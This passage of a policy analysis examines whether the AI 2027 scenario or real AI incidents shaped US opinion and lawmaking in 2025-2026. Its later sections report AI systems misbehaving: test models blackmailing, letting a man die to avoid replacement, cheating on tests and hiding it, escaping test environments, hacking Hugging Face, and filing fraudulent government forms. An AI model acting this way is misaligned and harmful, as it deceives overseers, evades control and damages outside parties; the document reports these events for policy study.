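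AI also ranks low among public concerns in other countries. Trippenbach and colleagues analysed June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and found that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries and areas, lists the economy, work, governance and safety as the top problems.

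### Whether the polls moved

If *AI 2027* or the book had made the public more concerned about AI, repeated polls should show a change after April or September 2025. The longest useful series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
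|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Pew Research Center's chart of these figures shows that Americans have grown more concerned about AI, with nearly all of the increase coming between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Concern was as high before *AI 2027* was published as it was two months afterward, and it barely changed in the year that included the book's publication and most of the video's 10 million views.

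The jump in 2023 shows that opinion can change quickly. ChatGPT had come out two weeks before the December 2022 survey, and millions of people tried it over the following months. The open letter calling for a six-month pause appeared in March 2023. A one-sentence statement on extinction, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, followed in May. The warnings may have contributed to the jump, but so may people's own use of ChatGPT, and Pew's question doesn't distinguish between their effects.

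The flat trend in Pew's surveys rules out a mass change in opinion, but the surveys would miss an effect on a few million of the scenario's readers. Suppose that five million American adults, about 2% of the total, read or watched *AI 2027*, and that half of them became more concerned than excited as a result. The national figure would rise by about one percentage point, which is within the latest survey's margin of error of 1.8 points either way. Pew's question about "daily life" is also not the best one for detecting fear of superintelligence.

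Worry about jobs did rise. The share of Americans who expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew data reported by TechSpot (2026). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology will make their own job obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a single year. *AI 2027*, a scenario about extinction, seems unlikely to explain why this worry rose while general concern did not. It does include job losses, but so did much ordinary news, and many workers had seen AI take over parts of their own jobs.

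It is too early to tell how the incidents and resignations of summer and autumn 2026 affected public opinion. Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June, before most of them. Gallup's September poll came after the July and August incidents, and its technology category was at 1%, up from less than half a percent in July. Since Gallup usually interviews about a thousand people, that difference could be a handful of respondents, and the category had also reached 1% in April. AP-NORC's poll came later still. Ortutay and Sanders, who report on it, write that the risk of AI escaping human control "has been emerging as a more pressing concern". That may well be right, but the poll has no earlier figure to compare with. A repeat of Pew's question in June 2027 would be a better test.

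### What people searched for

Search data give some indication of public attention between polls. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 open letters and the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots. By then *AI 2027* had been online for almost five months and the video for over a month, and neither had produced a comparable rise.

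This is suggestive, but search data are easy to misread. Search tools generally show a term's popularity relative to its own peak or to other terms, so a small but real increase can look flat beside a very popular term. People who had just heard about the scenario would probably search for its title, while people it had convinced might not search for anything. A parent who looks up "AI regulation" after reading about a suicide may want to know whether any rules exist, not to demand new ones. The data also end in autumn 2025, within weeks of the book's publication.

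### Reception in Chinese

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need public attention in China as well. A few weeks after *AI 2027* came out, researchers searched Chinese-language news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs for coverage of it. They analysed nine items, mostly from 4 to 7 April 2025: one news article, one forum discussion, two videos and five blog or social media posts.

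Most of the posts and videos had very few views, such as one video with 105 and one blog post with 24. The exception was a thread on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, which had about 155,000 views and at least 36 replies. Some contributors took the forecast seriously because of Kokotajlo's record, while others called it semi-science fiction or suspected it was meant to influence American policy. Many complained that it was biased against China.

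Several of the items left out the race with China, the part of the story that matters most for an agreement. The news article, which ran on the mainstream sites Sina Finance and The Paper, printed a timeline of *AI 2027* with every reference to China removed. One of the videos was a subtitled excerpt from the podcast interview that stopped before the sections on the race and on misalignment. One blogger discussed the race but referred to China by a nickname. The post with 24 views covered the race fully but called the scenario science fiction.

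The researchers thought that writers were probably censoring themselves. The *AI 2027* website was accessible in China without special software, even though it describes the theft of an American AI system and a revolt against the Communist Party. They suggested that the authorities hadn't blocked it because few people were reading it, and Chinese censors care most about material that could mobilise a crowd. They also proposed watching for changes, because if Beijing came to see AGI as a matter of national security, it might start to block foreign scenarios consistently and promote its own official line.

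That is reasonable to watch, but the evidence so far is thin. Nobody knows whether the news article's author, an editor or an official made the cuts, and nine items from the first few days can't show what happened after the video spread. They are even weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders have read, since officials can get the English original or a private translation. Many ordinary readers who relied on these summaries saw a warning about AI that left out the AI race, while those who discussed the original on Zhihu often saw it as an American document that portrayed China as the villain.

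## How lawmakers have used AI risk scenarios

National polls are a poor guide to the views of the few hundred people who write American laws. *AI 2027* might have affected any one of them, as *WarGames* affected Reagan. Lawmakers' reactions are also better documented than other readers', because lawmakers give interviews, question witnesses in public and sponsor bills.

### Telling influence from decoration

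Process tracing, which means looking for the evidence that each step of a causal claim should have left, can be used for lawmakers as well as for Reagan. For example, if *AI 2027* led a particular senator to support limits on AI research, the senator must have come across the scenario and then changed position. Ideally, a speech or draft bill would also contain an idea that is in the scenario and almost nowhere else.

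*AI 2027* was published in April 2025, so it can't have caused the European Union to adopt its AI Act in 2024. Political scientists call this kind of check a hoop test. A claim that fails it is ruled out, but a claim that passes gains little support. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports a claim because it is hard to explain in any other way, but most true claims leave no such evidence, so a claim can survive without it.

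A politician's citation of a scenario is weak evidence that it changed their mind, because politicians also cite books and films to support opinions they already hold. Suppose that a scenario changed the minds of 20 out of 100 lawmakers, and that 80% of those 20 would mention it in public, while 40% of the other 80 would mention it because it suited their argument. Then 16 lawmakers would cite it because it persuaded them, and 32 would cite it to support an existing opinion. Hearing a lawmaker cite the scenario would therefore raise the probability that it changed that lawmaker's mind from 20% to only 33% (16 of 48).

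A bill containing an unusual proposal from the scenario would be much stronger evidence that the scenario persuaded a lawmaker than a mention of it would be. Suppose that 20% of persuaded lawmakers would copy such a proposal into a bill, while only 1% of the others would come up with it independently. Finding such a bill would raise the probability that the lawmaker was persuaded from 20% to 83%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters more how a lawmaker uses a scenario than whether he or she mentions it.

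### What Vance said

The best-known claim about the influence of *AI 2027* is that Vice President JD Vance read it. The evidence is a remark near the end of *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), an hour-long interview published on 21 May 2025 that was mostly about religion, immigration and trade. The interviewer, *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, asked Vance how much he worried about AI and mentioned that the podcast's previous guest had been prophesying imminent doom.

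Vance was relaxed about AI's effect on jobs. He said there were more bank tellers than when the cash machine was invented, and he expected truck drivers to get more sleep and better wages. He was much more worried about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots, and about AI making cybersecurity impossible and bank accounts unsafe. He then added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

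Vance almost certainly meant *AI 2027*. He did not name the paper, but the previous guest, Kokotajlo, had come on the programme six days earlier to discuss it, according to the episode description of *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Vance did not say what he thought of the paper, and it is unclear whether he read all of it or only a few pages.

Douthat asked Vance whether the American government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "all sort of enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. He then mentioned Pope Leo XIV, whom he had just met, and said the church was better equipped than the American government to provide moral leadership on AI.

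Some people who want AI development to slow down saw this answer as a remarkable success for a document that was seven weeks old. In their view, Washington had treated every new technology as a contest with China for a decade, but the vice president had read about AI escaping human control and did not rule out a pause. He also made his objection conditional by asking whether China would hold back too, which is the deciding question in an assurance game but would not matter to a politician who saw no danger.

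Others saw Vance's remarks as a rejection of a pause, because he didn't say that one might be necessary and instead described what could go wrong if America tried it. Anyone who thinks a pause would lead to enslavement by China will choose to carry on. Vance may even have taken this objection from *AI 2027*, in which the Chinese company is only two months behind at the decisive moment, though he would have known that China was a competitor without reading it.

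The record fits the second reading better. Three months before the interview, at an AI summit in Paris, Vance had warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and he did not clearly depart from that view in the interview. The dangers he raised himself, lonely teenagers and hacked banks, are not the main subject of *AI 2027*. The *WarGames* case was convincing because a question to a responsible official was followed by an order on the same subject, and there is no public sign of a similar sequence in Vance's case.

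Vance later sounded more uneasy about AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that he used that phrase about some AI companies while discussing the end times with a Christian podcaster. Axios contrasts his tone with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. But Vance was using the language of his faith, as he did when he appealed to the Pope in 2025, and Kokotajlo does not seem to have influenced these remarks.

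### The hearing of June 2025

Five weeks after the Vance interview, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines have enslaved humanity. He said that the film's rogue army was a form of AGI, that China was trying to dominate AGI, and that "the nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress."

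Krishnamoorthi was using the film as an illustration, so this only resembles the wake-up call effect. The film was 26 years old, and he had been working on AI policy before he played it. On 12 June, he had joined the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and others in backing a bill that would require the National Security Agency to write a plan for protecting American AI from foreign adversaries (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). The scenario he feared also partly involved China, and he did not distinguish uncontrolled AI from AI controlled by Beijing.

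One witness, Mark Beall, told the committee that the United States was in two separate races. Beall is a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The first race was with China for commercial and military advantage, and he wanted America to win it. The second was the race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of the result whoever built it. To address this danger, he recommended a classified programme to test AI systems for loss of control and, if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, a narrow dialogue with China. He thought the two countries might be able to discuss limits on superintelligence if they could work out how to verify them.

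Several members took up his distinction. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia could lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control anywhere might create an independent AI that every country would have to deal with. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said he understood that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, and asked where the red line was. Beall answered that it was the point where an AI system could build its own successors.

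That mechanism drives the plot of *AI 2027*, yet nobody at the hearing mentioned the scenario. The committee had other sources for the same ideas. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified that extremely powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027, so even the date could have come from an AI company. The idea of machines that design better machines goes back to the 1960s. To support his warning about superintelligence, Beall cited Nobel laureates, winners of the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour) and AI developers who were reportedly buying bunkers.

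Members returned most often to evidence from a set of experiments. Clark described the test in which Claude, his company's model, blackmailed a fictional executive. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, said the test disturbed him and asked whether his own computer might turn on him and use his banking data. Krishnamoorthi brought up another Anthropic experiment, in which an AI let a man die to avoid being replaced, and pressed Clark until he confirmed it. Like scenarios, these tests used fictional situations, but they showed how a real system responded. Politicians apparently found that easier to use than a forecast, and they could question someone from the company responsible about it.

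The members were alarmed, but they favoured different policies. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then concluded that America had to win, and asked whether too much attention to safety might slow it down. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, answered "absolutely". Ritchie Torres of New York wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Seth Moulton of Massachusetts wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions, but he had warned about AI weapons in a newspaper article two years earlier, so he can't have got the idea from the hearing.

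*Washington is waking up to AGI*, published that week in the newsletter Transformer, said lawmakers had shown a grasp of the subject that was "unthinkable just months ago". If so, their understanding had improved in the first half of 2025, and *AI 2027* is one of several possible causes, along with the Claude experiments and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Transformer's author admitted that this optimism might be wishful thinking, since Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

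The hearing produced one proposal about AGI itself. Krishnamoorthi announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He did not explain how anyone would check an AI system's values, a problem that researchers have not solved. *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress*, a LessWrong post written after the hearing, noted that he had not yet introduced the bill. It is unclear whether he ever did. The bill had not become law by September 2026, and the United States still had no federal statute comparable to the EU's AI Act.

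### From scenarios to incidents in 2026

On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone there believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill everyone, but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

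Crane's question could be a one-line summary of the race ending. But the article traces many of the members' fears to Anthropic, which had just restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's apparent ability to hack banks and government agencies. Those fears came from a company's account of its own product. Members also raised many other concerns, including pornographic deepfakes, energy use, and the possibility that a military AI would refuse to kill on moral grounds. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, offered a short scenario of his own, in which Congress fails to set rules and ten years later "the house is on fire".

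After July, lawmakers mainly cited incidents rather than scenarios. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, and the sponsors of several new bills, including Moran, gave the breakout as their reason for acting. Thirteen months after asking Beall about automated research, Moran co-sponsored a bill that would let the government order companies to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). This roughly fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, since Moran was already interested in the issue, whatever the source of that interest, and the incident gave him an opportunity to act on it.

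Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, went further than almost anyone else in Congress in September 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. On 15 September he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington on AI legislation (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). He had arranged a private one-hour briefing for senators of both parties the next day. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which made *Slaughterbots*; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the OpenAI breakout (The Next Web, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

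No AI company was due to speak, a deliberate contrast with the Senate's 2023 forums, where technology executives had told senators what rules they could accept. Hinton brought his reputation, and Cotra could explain what the AI systems had done in the incident. The Next Web pointed out that outside researchers had discovered some of that behaviour before any company's monitoring detected it, which might lead senators to ask who was watching the systems as well as how capable they were.

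Sanders also uses the AI industry's own statements to support his proposals. When the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the ban, it listed promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. An earlier bill on data centres, which Sanders proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, opens with warnings from AI company executives, Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, followed by the open letters of 2023 and 2025. This is sensible advocacy, because a company head's warning that the company's own product may be dangerous is harder to dismiss than a scenario, which opponents can call a story.

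### Kokotajlo before the Senate

On 30 September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. He did not mention *AI 2027* in his five-minute speech, which he later published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He introduced himself as someone who had forecast the future of AI at OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly.

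He nevertheless told the senators much of its plot. He said AI companies would automate their own research, and gave a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028. People would come to resemble the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, dependent on explanations the AIs had written. Companies would mistake quick fixes for solutions, and misaligned systems would pass their tests and help build their successors. At each stage he cited a recent fact where the scenario had needed an invented one. For example, about a thousand AI agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and he warned that automated research could involve swarms hundreds of times larger. The agents had known they were exceeding their assigned tasks, and they had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests beforehand.

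In late 2026, Kokotajlo also quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who had written that he barely looked at raw code any more. *AI 2027* describes something similar, with a fictional safety team noticing that it understands less and less of what the AI is doing, but Kokotajlo used the real employee's words instead of the story.

Kokotajlo asked for far more openness about AI companies. He complained that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents and had spent just six days at OpenAI. He also wanted the companies to use less of their computing power for AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for it, and he suggested a figure such as 10%. This would slow the automation of research and leave more computing power for safety work and customers.

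His appearance is the clearest evidence that scenario writers can gain access to lawmakers, but it does not show how much the scenario contributed. He had left OpenAI over safety, which would have made him an obvious witness after the July incident even if he had never written *AI 2027*. But hundreds of people have left AI companies, and few of them had published a forecast that senators could compare with the news. The subcommittee may well have wanted him for both reasons.

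### Private channels

The AI Futures Project's private tabletop exercises could plausibly affect a congressional staffer more than a hearing does, because players have to make decisions and deal with the consequences. But the project has not published a list of the officials who took part or a comparison of their views before and after, so sessions cannot be linked to later bills.

The Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios for policymakers. The AI Act was already law, so European officials could use them only when applying or revising it. The Next Web describes Europe as debating how much of its AI rules to keep, which suggests that any influence from the scenarios has competed with strong pressure to cut those rules. There is no public record of an official crediting the scenarios with a decision.

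AI companies, like scenario authors, have private access to lawmakers. At the June 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi mentioned that Clark had told him at an earlier meeting about giving Claude his diary entries after the birth of his child. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, citing Punchbowl News, reports that OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September 2026 urging them to "act now" on safety legislation. Staffers who talk about superintelligence may have picked up the idea from a scenario, from a company trying to build it, or from both.

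### Access, vocabulary and votes

The strongest evidence that *AI 2027* influenced policymakers is their direct contact with the scenario and its lead author. The Vice President had read at least part of it within two months of publication, and Kokotajlo, its lead author, had testified to the Senate within 18 months. The evidence from lawmakers' vocabulary is more ambiguous. Members of both parties now talk about superintelligence, loss of control and AI that does its own research, which are all central to the scenario, but these terms were all in use before it was written.

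Lawmakers' silence about *AI 2027* may be only weak evidence that it didn't persuade them, because a politician may prefer not to credit a story in which robots take over the world, especially when there is a real incident to cite. The invented numbers from earlier assume that most persuaded lawmakers would name the scenario, so silence lowers the probability that it changed a lawmaker's mind from 20% to 8%. If only 10% of persuaded lawmakers would name it, and 5% of the rest, silence lowers the probability from 20% to 19%.

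There are hardly any votes to examine. By September 2026, Congress had been discussing AI for three years without passing a federal law to regulate it, according to The Next Web. Sponsoring a bill is a weaker commitment than voting for one, because it requires little of a lawmaker and most bills die in committee. Even with a recorded vote, showing that a risk scenario had influenced it would require a comparison, for instance between senators who attended Sanders's briefing and similar senators who were invited but had a scheduling conflict.

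Kokotajlo's proposal that Congress limit the share of computing power AI companies use for research offers a more practical test of his influence, because few other people have asked for such a limit. If a member of the subcommittee that heard him sponsored a bill containing one, that would be much better evidence than any number of speeches about a wake-up call.

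## Scenarios compared with real incidents in United States policy, 2025 to 2026

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, fifteen months before AI agents from a leading American company broke into another company's systems. For most of that time, the scenario was famous, but federal officials had no comparable incident to react to. They have done more about AI safety since the break-in in July 2026. It is hard to say why, because AI systems also became much more capable over the same months and an election was approaching.

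### Federal policy in the year after AI 2027

President Trump had decided to reduce AI regulation before the scenario existed. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's order requiring AI developers to test powerful models and share the results with the government. Three days later, he told senior officials to end all the measures Biden's administration had adopted to regulate advanced AI, according to Klare (2026) in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

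*AI 2027* did not visibly change this course. In June 2025, a few weeks after Vice President Vance said he had read the scenario, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

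In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and promised to remove regulatory barriers. The plan included sections on making AI secure by design and helping federal agencies respond to AI incidents, but it mainly presented AI as a race. Klare reads it as a bet that leaving companies alone was the best way to beat China.

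The administration also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. As late as spring 2026, its officials were pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency. A framework the White House proposed in 2026 would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The framework was still a proposal in July.

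This year's events are evidence against the simplest version of the wake-up call effect, in which a government reads a warning and acts on it. Policy might have been even looser without *AI 2027*, but there is no sign of that. *AI 2027* may also have influenced staff who later help write rules, but that slower effect would not be visible yet.

### Mythos and the change of tone

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic did not release it to the public but gave roughly 50 companies access. Platformer reports that the White House objected on security grounds when Anthropic proposed expanding access to 120 companies.

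By early May, officials who had mocked AI safety were planning to review powerful new models before their release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models. Platformer attributes the change to Anthropic's Mythos, though its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at the company. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) also credits Mythos with alarming officials, but notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it, which meant officials could not treat the problem as limited to one company's product.

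Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that lets the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to be covered and sets up a voluntary process for developers to submit them to the government before release. The order allows the government 30 days with each model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump had planned to sign it in late May but held off after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

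A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic also contributed to the new caution. In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" in response. A presidential memorandum of 6 June allows the government to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. The memorandum has little to do with the dangers in *AI 2027*, because it lets the government punish companies for restricting the military's use of AI, though Klare treats it and the order as signs of the same shift.

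Mythos is hard to classify as either a scenario or an incident. Officials worried mainly about what the model could do in the wrong hands, not about harm it had already done. But the model was real, and agencies could test it themselves. The National Security Agency used it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to the White House Accord

The most important incident came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation group METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained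 AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Anthropic then disclosed, between 30 July and 9 September, four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The company judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

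Some members of the House quickly introduced bills that cited the OpenAI breakout. The White House had nothing to announce by mid-September, although senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence without dealing properly with the risks. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (International Business Times, 2026) calls his resignation the "latest catalyst" for demands that Congress act. Two days after he resigned, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the resignation had "jolted awake" some lawmakers.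 She reported that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, were drafting a bill that her sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

Speaking in Ireland on 13 September, Trump attributed the warnings to "negative forces" that were raising "things that won't happen" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*), though he conceded that some regulation was needed (PBS News, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also called the recent fears a "hoax". On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Two days later, *White House is isolated in brushing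 off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported that Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The one-page accord calls for companies to have "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies also promised to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times (2026), in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

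The next day, Daniel Kokotajlo testified at Josh Hawley's Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue" AI. Hawley, a Republican, argued that AI companies should pay for the damage their agents do, but most of the subcommittee's Republicans were more worried about losing to China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government would let AI agents operate unchecked when it controls its internet so tightly. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted more than voluntary commitments, which he feared could turn out to be "empty declarations" (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

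### Which of these steps are binding

None of the new measures is a statute. The table shows where each one stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI security | 2 June | Binding on federal agencies, voluntary for companies |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill | Reported 10 September | Not passed, and not yet introduced on 23 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unveiled 23 September | Not passed |
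| Hawley's bill on liability | Announced 29 September | Not passed |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September | Voluntary |
| Demand that companies report incidents | 9 October | "Not optional", but with no stated penalty |
| Deadlines for carrying out the accord | 3 December | Voluntary |

The deadlines make the accord somewhat more specific. By 31 December, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

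Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force that oversees it, and other officials made a better argument to Curi (2026). They said in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that outside audits and reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law. A company that ignored a bad audit and reassured its investors might then be in legal trouble, even though the audit was voluntary. That could make it harder for companies to break their promises quietly, but it protects investors more than anyone else.

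Kupor also argued that legislation would be out of date almost as soon as it passed. Thune's version of the Senate bill would make testing models before release voluntary, while Democrats wanted to require it. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, wanted to let the Commerce Department write rules, but Thune thought this would give the executive branch too much power (Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

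### The case for incidents

The strongest evidence that incidents changed policy comes from October. Anthropic told the government that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, 19 of them in August. Police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that, on the day Anthropic contacted it, the task force announced that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the harm. The task force said that Anthropic's disclosure had prompted the announcement and showed why Trump had set up the task force and secured the accord.

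The *WarGames* case left the same kind of trail. The growing power of AI also does not easily explain the response, because much weaker models could have filled in a public form and sent a tip, as these models did. The State Department did not process any of the applications, and nobody had hacked its systems. An AI system's "fraudulent use" of the government's own services seems to have prompted the response.

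The accord also reflects the summer's incidents. Its promise about hacking covers what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had just done, whereas a response to *AI 2027* would more naturally have dealt with AI systems that design their successors. At the hearing, Hawley said the growing number of incidents raised the question of liability. Liu describes the Hugging Face break-in as the senators' main example of why the danger was no longer hypothetical.

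Incidents can't explain all of United States policy in this period. The June order came before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't have caused it, and the President spent the two months after the break-in dismissing the danger. Coxon's resignation also apparently drew a stronger reaction from Congress than some of the incidents had, although it revealed no new behaviour by any AI system.

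Officials' stated reasons are also not fully reliable, since a real break-in is easier to cite in public than a scenario. If incidents drive policy, each new rule should resemble the latest incident, the agencies that an AI system has affected should push hardest for rules, and interest should fade after a year without an incident. These patterns would be better evidence than the stated reasons.

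### Scenarios as a guide to what the incidents meant

Supporters of scenarios can accept all this and still argue that *AI 2027* and similar warnings deserve part of the credit, because they taught people what to look for. On this view, the warnings helped officials see the secret coordination of 700 agents as an early form of losing control and not just an expensive software fault.

The hearing offers some support. Its title included the word "rogue", and one of its five witnesses was Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, called the incidents "warning shots", which suggests he already expected something worse. Witnesses also discussed AI systems that build better AI systems, although the agents at Hugging Face had not done this. Five days later, Kokotajlo told the New York City Council, as he had told the senators, that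 the incident showed how developers can miss a failure in their safety work (Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). That claim is central to *AI 2027*.

However, no senior official appears to have said that a scenario changed their mind. Those who mentioned frightening stories about AI mostly did so to reject them. Sacks had complained of a "doomer industrial complex". Thune said that "the threats are real" but also that many people were fear-mongering, and he thought some of Trump's resistance was a reaction to public "paranoia and noise".

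On the day he signed the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Use of the term in government documents would therefore increase enormously after September 2026, but the increase would not show whether anyone feared superintelligence in the usual sense.

The content of the measures is more informative. If scenarios shaped how officials understood the incidents, the new rules should cover dangers that the incidents did not involve, and some proposals do. A bill by Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control, and the Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence. But neither has passed, and other books, letters and researchers had made the same arguments. So far, the ideas in *AI 2027* are easiest to find in the proposals that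 are furthest from becoming law, while the steps the administration has taken deal with hacking, audits and incident reporting.

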